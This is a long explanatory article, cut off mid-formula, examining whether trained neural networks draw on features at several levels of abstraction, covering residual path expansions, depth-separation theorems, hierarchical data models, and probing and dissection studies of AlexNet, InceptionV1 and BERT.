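# Do trained neural networks combine several levels of abstraction to produce their outputs?

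## What the question means

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Nobody writes out the rules it follows; training adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs match the training examples well enough. Suppose a trained network labels a photograph "dog". Some numbers in its early layers may track the texture of fur, some in later layers may track the shape of an ear, and near the end a single number may roughly represent "dog". The label could depend directly on that last number alone, with fur and ears mattering only because they helped to compute it. Or fur texture, ear shape and "dog" could each affect the label directly, so that different fur would affect the answer even if the "dog" number stayed the same.

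How to explain the label depends on which of these is true. If the label depends only on "dog", an account of the last few layers covers the final decision. If fur also affects the output through a separate path, that account omits part of the cause, and someone relying on it may mispredict how the network will label a hairless breed.

### Layers, features and the residual stream

Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron is the unit that computes one of these sums, and a layer's activations are the numbers it passes on. A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the network represents, either in one neuron or in a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations.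 A feature's level of abstraction is how far it is from raw input detail. For example, "ear" is more abstract than fur texture, and "dog" is more abstract than "ear". Depth is a layer's position between input and output. Abstraction and depth often increase together, so they are easy to confuse.

The usual account of why depth helps comes from Bengio, LeCun and Hinton's Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. They believe depth helps through a form of composition, in which each layer combines the previous layer's features in many different ways to create more abstract ones. They point out that deep networks often generalise better than shallow networks with the same number of parameters, so the benefit must come from more than size. This comparison shows that depth helps, but it doesn't show that composition is the reason.

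In the simplest design each layer sees only what the previous one passed on, h_(l+1) = f_l(h_l), where h_l is the list of activations entering layer l and f_l is what that layer computes. Most large networks now use a residual design instead:

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

The layer adds its result to what it received and passes on the sum. Applying the rule over and over, from the input h_0 up to the last of L layers, gives

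h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + … + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

This running sum is called the residual stream. If layer 3 adds a fur-texture direction to it, that direction stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the final output step can read it alongside whatever layer 40 added. This design makes it easy for low-level features to reach the output directly, although the output step may not use them. Low-level features can also reach late layers in the simpler design, because neurons in successive layers can copy a feature forward unchanged. A late layer can therefore hold something quite close to the pixels.

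Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to specify the computations inside trained networks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews the field. Much of the evidence on levels of abstraction comes from a few of its tools. A probe is a small classifier trained on one layer's activations to find out whether they contain certain information, such as a dog's breed. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the network would predict if it stopped there. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its activations with an average or with values from another input, and measuring how the output changes.

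### The claim and its source

Joshua Clancy wrote in *What's in the box*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by May 2024, that "most mature input-to-output mappings involve multiple pathways at multiple levels of abstraction". A mature mapping is the input-to-output function of a network trained until it does its task well. A pathway, in Clancy's usage, is a chain of causes that runs through the layers from the network's input to its output. It can branch and cross other pathways.

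The sentence occurs in a discussion of what Clancy calls detectors, neurons that fire only when a particular combination of inputs is present. When detectors build on detectors, each responds to something more specific than the last. A chain might start with edges, continue with ears and muzzles, and end with one breed in one pose. Clancy defines a neuron's generality as the set of training inputs that push its activation past a threshold, s = {x ∈ X : f_i(x) > θ}, and this set shrinks with each step along a pure chain of detectors. On most inputs, then, the topmost detectors would not fire, and the network would have to rely on something lower down to produce its output.

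That is a reasonable case for using several levels, but Clancy also describes a way around it. Some neurons, which the essay calls triggers, fire when any one of several inputs is present, as a "mammal" neuron might for a dog, a cat or a horse. Triggers widen the set of inputs again. A network with enough of them can have highly abstract features that are active on a great many inputs, which makes the argument from rarity much weaker.

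Catching a ball is a better illustration. In Clancy's version, one route through the network recognises that this is a moment for catching and triggers the catching response. Another carries the ball's size, shape and location through to the detailed movements that put the hand in the right place at the right time. The abstract fact "catch it" cannot supply those details. But catching requires an elaborate output, whereas the dog classifier returns one word and need not keep fine detail once it has recognised the animal.

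The essay contains no data. Clancy reasons from general premises about networks without loops, and says that the predictions are untested and that testing them would require software that did not yet exist. One prediction is that a third type of neuron, which transforms information continuously and fires as often as its inputs, will appear at every level of abstraction. This listed prediction comes close to the quoted sentence. Even if it is correct, features at every level might still all feed into a single feature at the top.

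The most original part of the essay is a split between features that recognise the input and features that drive the output. Clancy calls the boundary the "signifier divide" and bases the argument for it on the benefit of reuse. If twenty unrelated situations all call for running away, a network does better to build one "run" routine and connect all twenty to it than to learn to run twenty times. A neuron at the head of that routine is easier to describe by what it causes than by a list of the situations that set it off. The essay also argues that features carry more information about the input in each successive layer up to the divide, and less after it, since "run" keeps no record of which danger was present.

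This complicates the phrase "most abstract features". In a network that produces an image or a movement, abstraction would rise up to the divide and then fall, as general commands pick up the detail needed to carry them out. The most abstract features would then be somewhere in the middle layers. Clancy compares the part after the divide to a company where each rank makes the chief executive's strategy more specific. A classifier is different because its label is a summary of the input, and Clancy holds that such a network has no substantial output side. A generator that turns random noise into a picture lacks a substantial input side.

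Clancy grants that the divide will usually be blurred, and that one could in principle describe an edge detector by its distant effects on the output, or an output neuron by the 60,000 situations in which it fires. The simpler description decides which side of the divide a neuron falls on, but simplicity of description is hard to measure. In October 2023 Clancy guessed, in *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, that recognition neurons could be identified by their almost linear response to their inputs. But in the later essay the typical recognition neuron is a detector, which is selective because it is nonlinear.

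### Three definitions of abstraction

Whether a network combines several levels of abstraction depends on how one ranks the levels. Researchers rank them in at least three ways: by compression, invariance and geometry.

Clancy measures a feature's abstraction by compression, as the ratio of the bits in the relevant part of the input to the bits in the feature itself: A = B(X) : B(Y), where B is bandwidth. A yes-or-no neuron that receives a patch of 3 × 3 greyscale pixels, each stored in 8 bits, takes in 9 × 8 = 72 bits and outputs 1, so it scores 72:1. A yes-or-no neuron that receives 100 × 100 such pixels takes in 80,000 bits and scores 80,000:1. If the small one detects an edge and the large one detects a dog, the dog detector scores as more abstract, as it should.

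However, the ratio doesn't depend on what the neurons detect. In an untrained network with random weights, a yes-or-no neuron over 10,000 pixels still scores 80,000:1, even though it responds to nothing anyone could name. The ratio mostly measures how much of the picture a neuron receives input from, which grows with depth in an ordinary image network because of how the network is built. Clancy acknowledges this, noting that a classifier early in its training already filters out a lot of information, but does so badly. The word "relevant" in the definition should rule out such cases, but we can't decide which pixels are relevant to a feature without already knowing what the feature represents.

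A variant in the same essay replaces bandwidth with entropy, the average information that a variable carries, and gives even odder results. A neuron that fires on one image in a thousand carries about 0.011 bits per image, not 1. If the input still counts as 72 bits, the 3 × 3 detector's ratio rises from 72:1 to about 6,300:1 just because it fires rarely, and a dead neuron, which never fires, gets the highest possible score.

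*Empiricism without Magic*, by Buckner, judges how abstract a feature is by its invariance, meaning how much "nuisance variation" it can absorb without changing. For a triangle, this variation includes differences in size or rotation, which have no bearing on whether the thing is a triangle. The paper starts from an old puzzle about how a mind, or a machine, can get from particular triangles with incompatible properties to triangles in general. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley mocked him for it. Buckner's answer draws on convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small detectors all over the picture. Step by step, these networks convert a representation of a particular example into formats that tolerate more and more nuisance variation.

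One can test whether a feature is invariant by rotating or rescaling the input and checking whether the feature's response changes. A neuron with random weights has no particular reason to pass this test, but a dead neuron always passes because its output never changes. The feature must therefore also be selective. For example, a triangle detector should keep responding when the triangle is rotated and stop when a square replaces it. Which changes a feature should ignore depends on the task. A network can ignore the direction of a dog's head when labeling an image "dog", but it needs that information to tell where the dog is looking.

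The two definitions contradict each other on one type of neuron. An example is a neuron that fires for an ear at any of three sizes, and so keeps the ear but discards its size. Buckner defines abstraction as this kind of discarding. Clancy treats the size as noise because it is irrelevant to whether something is an ear, and concludes that filtering it out does not raise the level of abstraction.

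The geometric definition concerns how a whole layer arranges its inputs. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) explains it with berries that vary in colour and shape. The layer's activations serve as coordinates, so each berry is a point. If red and blue berries of two shapes fall on the four corners of a rectangle, changing the colour moves the point in the same direction for either shape. A classifier trained to tell red from blue on berries of one shape will then work on the other shape without further training. If each neuron instead responds only to one combination of colour and shape, a classifier can still learn to separate red from blue, but what it learns on one shape fails on the other. Johnston and Fusi call a representation abstract only if it allows this transfer, and they found such representations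 in networks trained on several tasks at once.

Johnston and Fusi measure how abstract a layer is by training a linear classifier on one half of the range of conditions and testing it on the other half. If the layer is perfectly abstract, the classifier does as well on the second half as it would after training on the full range. A stricter version uses linear regression, which has to recover the exact value of a variable, so it picks up small distortions that a classifier would miss.

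The geometric definition is the easiest of the three to apply, but it is also the furthest from the idea of a hierarchy from fur to ear to dog. It measures how a layer represents a variable, even one as simple as colour. Colour might well count as abstract at the first layer, since a weighted sum of the pixels can often distinguish red berries from blue ones, whatever their shape. A finding that later layers are more abstract in the geometric sense therefore leaves open whether their features are more compressed or more tolerant of nuisance variation.

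### Three readings of the question

Even with an agreed definition, "combines several levels" can refer to claims of very different strength. Let z be the fur-texture feature, d the "dog" feature, and y the score that decides the label.

On the weak reading, the network computes features at several levels of abstraction on the way to its output. It computes a lower-level feature z, uses z to help compute a higher-level feature d, and uses d to compute the output y. Bengio and colleagues' account of depth implies this much, and a researcher can support it with probes alone, by finding texture in the early layers and object categories in the later ones.

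The middle reading adds that lower-level features also reach the output by routes that bypass the higher ones, so the score is y = g(d, z) rather than y = g(d). A purely serial hierarchy, in which each level of features feeds only the next, satisfies the weak reading but not this one, however many levels it has. Probes cannot distinguish the two cases, because z is present in the network either way. A researcher could distinguish them by holding d fixed, changing z and checking whether y changes. Holding d fixed is difficult, because the direction labelled "dog" may capture only part of what the network represents about dogs. Some of the influence of fur would then run through the rest of that representation and could be mistaken for a bypass.

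On the strong reading, the network performs or generalises worse without the combination. Clancy's sentence asserts at least the middle reading, since it mentions several pathways, not just several levels. The essay also leans towards the strong reading, because it calls the belief that higher abstraction is always better a mistake and assumes throughout that training shapes a network's parts according to how much they improve the output.

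Researchers can test the strong reading in two ways, which can give different results. They can remove the fur route from a trained network and measure how much worse it performs, or they can train a second network that never had such a route and compare the two. Removing the route may hurt performance only because the later layers had adjusted to it, in which case the second network could perform just as well as the original. Removal may also do no visible harm because another route carries the same information. The result can also depend on the test data. A direct connection from fur to "dog" could raise accuracy on photographs like those in the training set but lower it on photographs of hairless breeds, so the strong reading might hold only for the first set.

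## What theory predicts about depth and levels

A residual network's output is a sum that includes contributions from paths of every length, whatever its weights are. Whether those paths carry features from different levels of abstraction, and whether the network needs them, depends on the task.

### Paths through a residual network

Take a network with three residual blocks, where a block is one or more layers with a connection that bypasses them. Suppose first that each block is linear, so that it only multiplies its input by fixed weights. If 1 stands for the bypass, the output for an input x is

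(1 + f₃)(1 + f₂)(1 + f₁)x

and multiplying out the brackets gives

x + (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)x + (f₂f₁ + f₃f₁ + f₃f₂)x + f₃f₂f₁x

Each of the eight terms corresponds to a path. The term f₃f₁x goes through block 1, bypasses block 2 and goes through block 3. One path has length 0, three have length 1, three have length 2, and one has length 3. If the blocks multiply by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and x is 1, the output is 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98. The path of length 0 contributes 1, the paths of length 1 contribute 0.8, those of length 2 contribute 0.17, and the full path contributes 0.01. Without the bypasses, only the full path would exist, and the output would be 0.01.

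Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) pointed out in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that each extra block doubles the number of paths through a residual network. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through between 19 and 35 of them. But the number of paths of a given length is a poor measure of their influence. If each block multiplies its input by 0.1, a path through k blocks contributes 0.1^k, and the average path length, weighted by contribution, is about 5 blocks, compared with 27 unweighted.

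In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split the computation of small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, into paths from input word to predicted word. The shortest path bypasses every layer and has access only to the current word, so it can contribute only how often one word follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Longer paths run through attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, so the prediction can also depend on earlier words. The shortest path is a clear case of a low-level feature with its own route to the output. However, Elhage and colleagues obtained this result by leaving out the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the nonlinear layers that alternate with attention in a full-sized model.

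A path's presence in the sum also doesn't show that the output depends on it, because paths can cancel. If f₂ = −1, the middle bracket is zero, so the output is zero even though the sum still contains all eight paths. A real block could similarly cancel a single direction in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do delete information this way. So the expansion alone cannot establish the middle reading, that lower-level features reach the output by routes that bypass the higher-level ones.

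### What nonlinear blocks change

With nonlinear blocks the brackets no longer multiply out. The three-block network computes

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

and in general nobody can split f₂(x + f₁(x)) into one part due to x and another due to f₁(x). Suppose f₂ outputs zero until its input passes 1, so that f₂(u) = max(0, u − 1), and suppose x and f₁(x) are both 0.6. Given either one alone, f₂ outputs 0. Given their sum, 1.2, it outputs 0.2. That 0.2 belongs to neither path.

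*The Residual Expansion*, a post on LessWrong, wrote a transformer as a plain sum over paths, and a commenter pointed out that the MLP layers rule this out. The same discussion raised a problem with treating the paths as an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged. Unlike separately trained models, overlapping paths affect each other, so removing one can change what another computes. The paths also share weights, so a fault in block 1 affects the half of all paths that pass through it. Veit and colleagues accept that residual networks are "not strict ensembles", even though deleting single blocks from a trained one did little harm.

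Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what remains of the path sum in the nonlinear case. They multiply each block's output by a number λ and show that a stack of n blocks F₁ to Fₙ, applied to an encoded input z, computes

R(z) = z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³)

The first sum contains the paths through one block. The second contains pairs, but in a different form from the linear case. The product F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z), where F′ⱼ(z) is the derivative of block j at z, is roughly how much block j's output changes when block i slightly shifts block j's input. Feeding block i's output into block j would instead give Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)). The proof adds one block at a time. If X is the output of the first n − 1 blocks, the next block adds λFₙ(X), and a Taylor expansion of Fₙ around z turns this into λFₙ(z) plus the new pair terms.

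Dherin and Munn prove a narrower result than the one they describe, which is that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging an ensemble. The expansion is reliable for smooth blocks and small λ, but an ordinary residual network has λ = 1. In the threshold example, the derivative of f₂ at 0.6 is zero, so the formula contains no interaction between the blocks and misses the 0.2. The formula would be right for any λ below 2/3, because then the sum never reaches the threshold.

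The formula is more useful for explaining why deep residual networks are hard to train. The number of terms grows roughly as 2ⁿ, and the output can grow with it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Dherin and Munn could not train an unscaled network of 100 blocks without normalisation, a step that rescales the activations. When they set λ = 1/√n, the network reached 89.0% accuracy without normalisation, the same as the normalised one. This supports their account of the instability, but it is not evidence about which levels of abstraction a trained network uses, because the formula also holds for random weights.

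*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a nonlinear network as a sum of paths plus a remainder, without assuming that λ is small. In the paper's experiments, the sum could come close to the original output, but the remainder does not necessarily vanish as the expansion becomes more detailed. The method also includes weights that the analyst chooses, so the same network can be divided among its paths in more than one way. For linear networks, the remainder is zero and the expansion equals the exact path sum.

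### Why depth helps on hierarchical tasks

The path expansion describes what a residual network can combine. A separate body of theory asks when a deep network has an advantage over a shallow one, and its standard example is a zigzag. Let m(x) rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then fall back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two rectified linear neurons are enough to compute it:

m(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

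Applying m to its own output gives two peaks, and applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2^k straight segments. Twenty layers of two neurons each therefore produce 1,048,576 segments. Each neuron in a network with a single hidden layer can add only one bend, so such a network needs over a million neurons to produce the same zigzag.

Matus Telgarsky turned this idea into a theorem in 2015. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version stating that for every k there is a classification problem that a network with two neurons in each of 2k layers solves perfectly, while any shallow network with fewer than exponentially many neurons misclassifies a constant fraction of the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the deep network's small size to its repeated use of one module. This is a form of composition, but it supports only the weak reading, on which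 a network computes features at several levels on the way to its output, because each use of the module needs only the output of the previous one. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would find the deep solution.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied learning directly, using artificial data called the Random Hierarchy Model. They generated each example from the label downwards. A label produces a group of s high-level features, chosen from m alternative groups. Each of those features produces a group of s lower-level features in the same way, and so on for L levels. In a picture, the label might produce a face, a body and a background, and the face might produce eyes, a nose and a mouth. The alternative groups for a feature are synonyms. The rules are random, but no group can stand for two different features,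 so the lowest-level features always determine the label.

The bottom level has d = s^L symbols, and these are all the network receives. With eight classes, eight possible features at each level, eight synonyms per feature, groups of two and three levels, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need roughly

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

training examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. (They count a task as learned once the error is below a tenth of the error from guessing.) Two-layer networks, tested on a version with two levels, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with d.

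The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. A given group of bottom-level symbols appears slightly more often with some labels than with others. If v is the number of features at each level, the relative size of this imbalance is about (m^L/mv)^(−1/2). With P training examples, the random error in measuring it is about (P/(n_c·mv))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L, and with more examples the imbalance is detectable. Synonyms have the same imbalance, so training can give them the same internal representation, in effect replacing each group with the feature it stands for. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network after one step of training. In full networks, they found that swapping synonyms at level l made almost no difference to the activations from layer l + 1 onwards. These later layers are more abstract by Buckner's definition,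 because nuisance variation affects them less.

This model is a counterexample to the general claim that a good network must combine levels. Once the top-level features are fixed, the choice of synonyms below them doesn't affect the label, so a network can discard all the lower levels and still classify every input correctly. But the network needs the lower levels in order to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues built a second version of the data with the same hierarchy, but in which each low-level group occurred equally often with every label. Deep networks did little better than guessing on this version, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

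*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a similar kind of task. The label is y = g(h), so here too it depends only on the top feature, h. This single number summarises a moderate number of intermediate features, which themselves summarise a much larger input of d numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a three-layer network learns the intermediate features and then h from about d^1.5 training examples. Kernel methods, which use a fixed set of features instead of learning new ones, need about d² examples to learn even the simplest part of the function. For d = 10,000, that is a million examples against a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof covers layers trained one after another, but simulations suggest that the same thing happens when they are trained together.

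### A label that depends on several levels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, analysed a task in which it does not. Their label is a weighted sum over levels:

y = α₂G₂(x) + α₃G₃(x) + … + α_L·G_L(x)

Each G builds on the ones before it, and G_ℓ is a polynomial of degree 2^ℓ, so a higher level means a more complicated function of the input. The weights start at α₂ = 1 and fall steeply at higher levels. The network that learns the task has a matching design. Its layers can take input from several earlier layers, and its output is the sum of the results of all the layers.

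Their small worked example shows what this means for the middle reading. Write q = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ for the lower-level feature and p = (q + x₃²)² for the higher-level one. The label is

y = q + 0.1p

When p is fixed at 100, y still varies with q. If q = 9 and x₃² = 1, then y = 19, but if q = 1 and x₃² = 9, then y = 11. A network whose output depends only on p must produce the same output for both inputs, so an accurate network needs another route from q to the output. None of the other results above requires such a route, which makes Allen-Zhu and Li's setting the closest formal match to Clancy's claim that mature mappings involve several pathways at several levels. It also satisfies the strong reading, since a network without the lower-level route would do worse. Because the weights fall with each level, the most abstract features contribute least to the output.

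The same example shows why such a task is hard to learn one layer at a time. Suppose we train only the part of the network that can represent polynomials of degree 4. It should learn q, which doesn't involve x₃. But the squared term in the label contains 0.1x₃⁴, which also has degree 4, so fitting some of that reduces the error too. The network might instead learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, and the mistake would carry over to any higher layer that builds on this feature. When all the layers train together, the higher ones gradually account for the squared term, so including x₃ in the lower ones no longer reduces the error, and the lower-level feature moves back towards q. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction.

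They also bound the size of the correction. Once the first ℓ layers fit the label to within an error ε, the squared error in the features of a lower layer ℓ′ is at most on the order of (α²_(ℓ+1) + ε²)/α²_ℓ′. Suppose the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and ε² is no larger than α²_(ℓ+1). Training only the first level then leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in the first level's features, and training the second level as well reduces it to about 0.0001. A companion theorem guarantees that the whole network can learn the task with data and time polynomial in d. The guarantee covers very few levels for any realistic input, because the number of levels has to grow more slowly than log log d, which is only about 2.6 when d is a million.

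Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. Training only the first nine convolutional layers gave 67.3% accuracy. Freezing those nine and training the rest raised it only to 69.8%. Freezing just the first layer and training all the others raised it to 79.9%, about the same as training the whole network together from the start. The weights of the lower layers hardly changed, with correlations above 0.9 between old and new, so a small correction to them added about ten percentage points of accuracy.

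This is good evidence that higher layers improve the lower ones during training, but not that lower-level features have their own route to the output. VGG, an older type of image network without bypass connections, also did much worse when Allen-Zhu and Li trained it layer by layer. Every feature in VGG has to pass through all the later layers, so higher layers can evidently improve lower ones without a bypass.

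The main objection to using this theory to support Clancy is that Allen-Zhu and Li built the several levels into the label. They show that a network can learn such a function, but whether the labels of photographs or the next words of sentences are functions of this kind is an empirical question. One of their theorems relaxes the assumption. If the true label only approximately follows a multi-level formula, the trained network does nearly as well as the best formula of that type, but this helps only if that formula predicts the label well.

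Their argument that real data has this structure rests on CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of images correctly and going from depth 7 to depth 8 adds less than one percentage point of accuracy. These comparisons between networks of different depths show that simple features are enough to classify most images, but a deep network could still classify the same images from its top features alone.

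A better reason to expect labels with several levels is that networks may have trouble learning anything else. *The staircase property* (2021) compares a long product, x₁x₂x₃…x_k, with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃…x_k, where each input is +1 or −1. Networks can learn the sum efficiently but not the product alone. Knowing all but one of the product's factors gives no information about its sign, so training has no partial solution to improve on. In the sum, x₁ by itself is a rough approximation, and learning it makes x₁x₂ easier to learn.

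Learning also fails in this way on the Random Hierarchy Model without its low-level imbalances, and the simplest case of that model is this product problem. So the tasks that networks learn well are probably ones where low-level features correlate with the label. But Clancy needs more than this correlation. In the original Random Hierarchy Model, the low-level features correlate with the label but add no information about it once the top-level features are known.

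### Three accounts of what the layers do

All of these tasks have a built-in hierarchy. Nobody knows the hierarchy in advance for a real language model, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour how it uses its layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) set out three possibilities in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* and derived measurable predictions for each.

If a network uses depth compositionally, each layer builds new, higher-level features from those below it. Easy inputs should then need fewer layers, so their representations should stop changing early. Shallow and deep networks should also have similar early layers, and the deep network's later layers should add higher levels of abstraction.

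Under incremental refinement, each layer moves the representation a small step along a smooth path. A deeper network takes more, smaller steps along the same path, and neighbouring steps point in similar directions.

Under ensemble averaging, many layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. The steps again get smaller as the network gets deeper, but neighbouring steps point in nearly unrelated directions, because much of each step is that layer's own error. This is a stronger claim than Dherin and Munn's, whose "ensemble" only means that the output can be written as a sum, which leaves open whether errors cancel.

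| Account | Size of each layer's change in a deeper network | Neighbouring changes | Depth-related loss with L layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional use of depth | Early layers stay the same; extra layers add new features | No general prediction | Depends on the data |
| Incremental refinement | Shrinks, roughly as 1/L | Similar directions | About 1/L³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Shrinks, roughly as 1/L | Nearly unrelated | About 1/L |

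The two exponents in the last column come from how errors add up. Under refinement, the layers follow a smooth curve in L straight steps, each with an error of about 1/L². If the errors are independent, the total is √L times the error of one step, or √L/L² = L^(−3/2). The loss grows with the square of the total error, so it scales as 1/L³. Under averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/L, so the total is √L/L = L^(−1/2) and the loss scales as 1/L. Doubling the number of layers therefore divides the depth-related loss by eight under refinement and by two under averaging.

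Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. When every layer of the 128-layer network had the same weights, which makes the changes from layer to layer smooth, the exponent was close to 3 by the end of training. When the layers had independent weights, it stayed close to 1. However, the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, so the exponent can't distinguish the two accounts unless training is complete, and the direction of neighbouring changes is also needed as evidence. In language models, they measured an exponent of roughly 1, which they attribute mostly to averaging.

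If Liu and colleagues are right, most of a language model's layers do similar work, so an output that draws on many layers doesn't necessarily draw on many levels of abstraction. But they regard their results as also consistent with the layers forming a few groups, with composition between the groups and averaging within each one. Extra layers would then make the groups larger without adding levels, and the loss would still fall as 1/L.

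## What can be read from each layer

A network computes its label from the activations of its last layer. If fur texture affects the label independently of the "dog" feature, the last layer must carry some information about fur that "dog" doesn't imply. The absence of such information would refute the middle reading, on which lower-level features affect the output without going through higher-level ones. Finding it wouldn't be enough to confirm that reading, because the output step may not use it.

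### Detectors in image networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for neurons that respond to concepts people can name. They combined several image collections with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values. They scored each concept by dividing the area where these regions overlapped the concept's labelled regions by the total area the two covered. If a neuron's highest score exceeded 0.04, they counted it as a detector for the concept with that score.

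This is a low threshold. If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels and dogs occupy 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels gives a score of 80/1,920, or about 0.042. The neuron counts as a dog detector even though 92% of the area it marks contains no dog. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues' *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, counts the detectors in each layer of AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. This copy of AlexNet had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene. For the counts below, people wrote a short phrase describing the image patches that activated each neuron most, and raters then checked whether the phrase fitted.

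| Layer | Neurons with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Object part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors make up 96% of the describable neurons in the first layer, 44% in the third and 18% in the fifth. Over the same layers, the share of object detectors rises from 4% to 44% to 59%. Abstraction therefore increases with depth on average, but the levels overlap heavily. The third layer has 108 colour and texture detectors and 109 object detectors, and the fifth still has 35 for colour and texture. AlexNet has no bypass connections, so this information must have passed through each earlier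 layer, and it is available to the last three layers alongside the information about objects.

The level of abstraction assigned to a neuron also depends on whether a person or software describes it. People described one neuron in the fourth layer as a window detector, while the software matched it to a chequered texture. People described another as "horizontal lines", while the software labelled it "crosswalk". The software was least reliable near the input, where raters accepted 37% of its labels, compared with 71% in the fifth layer. Its vocabulary included 584 objects but only 11 colours and 47 textures.

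The mix of detectors in a layer depends on how the network was trained as well as on the layer's depth. Zhou and colleagues also examined versions of AlexNet that had learned from unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from them. The fifth layer of these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. In a network that had learned to colour greyscale pictures, that layer had almost no colour detectors, presumably because the input contained no colour.

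All these counts rest on the assumption that single neurons are the right units to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to AlexNet's fifth-layer activations, which mixes the neurons together without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts that single neurons matched fell by 80%. Yet when Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above on rotated activations, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. So a layer can contain a feature that no single neuron matches. In another image network, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors that earlier work on single neurons had missed. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large learned set.

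That earlier work includes *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which examined both the responses of InceptionV1's neurons and the connections between them. Its main example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues tested these neurons with artificial curves and rotated photographs, and showed that weights set by hand could largely reproduce their behaviour. The network builds these curve detectors mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors, and the next layer uses them to detect circles and spirals. In a later layer, a dog-head detector combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

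The weights are better evidence for the weak reading than a count of detectors by layer, because they show lower-level features being inputs to higher-level ones. They also show one neuron combining levels in a single step, with both fur (a texture) and a snout (a part) as inputs. Some neurons have no clear level. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious feature in common.

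### Does BERT follow the order of a grammar textbook?

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually analysed a sentence in stages. It labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, worked out the grammatical structure, and picked out names. It then determined who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for these stages in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained probes for each kind of analysis and found that the information appeared across BERT's layers in roughly the traditional order.

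They located each task in two ways. In the first, a probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights s₀, s₁, …, s_L, which add up to 1. The task's "centre of gravity" is then Σ ℓ·s_ℓ. In the second, probes get access to one more layer at a time. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement when layer ℓ becomes available, the task's expected layer is

Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

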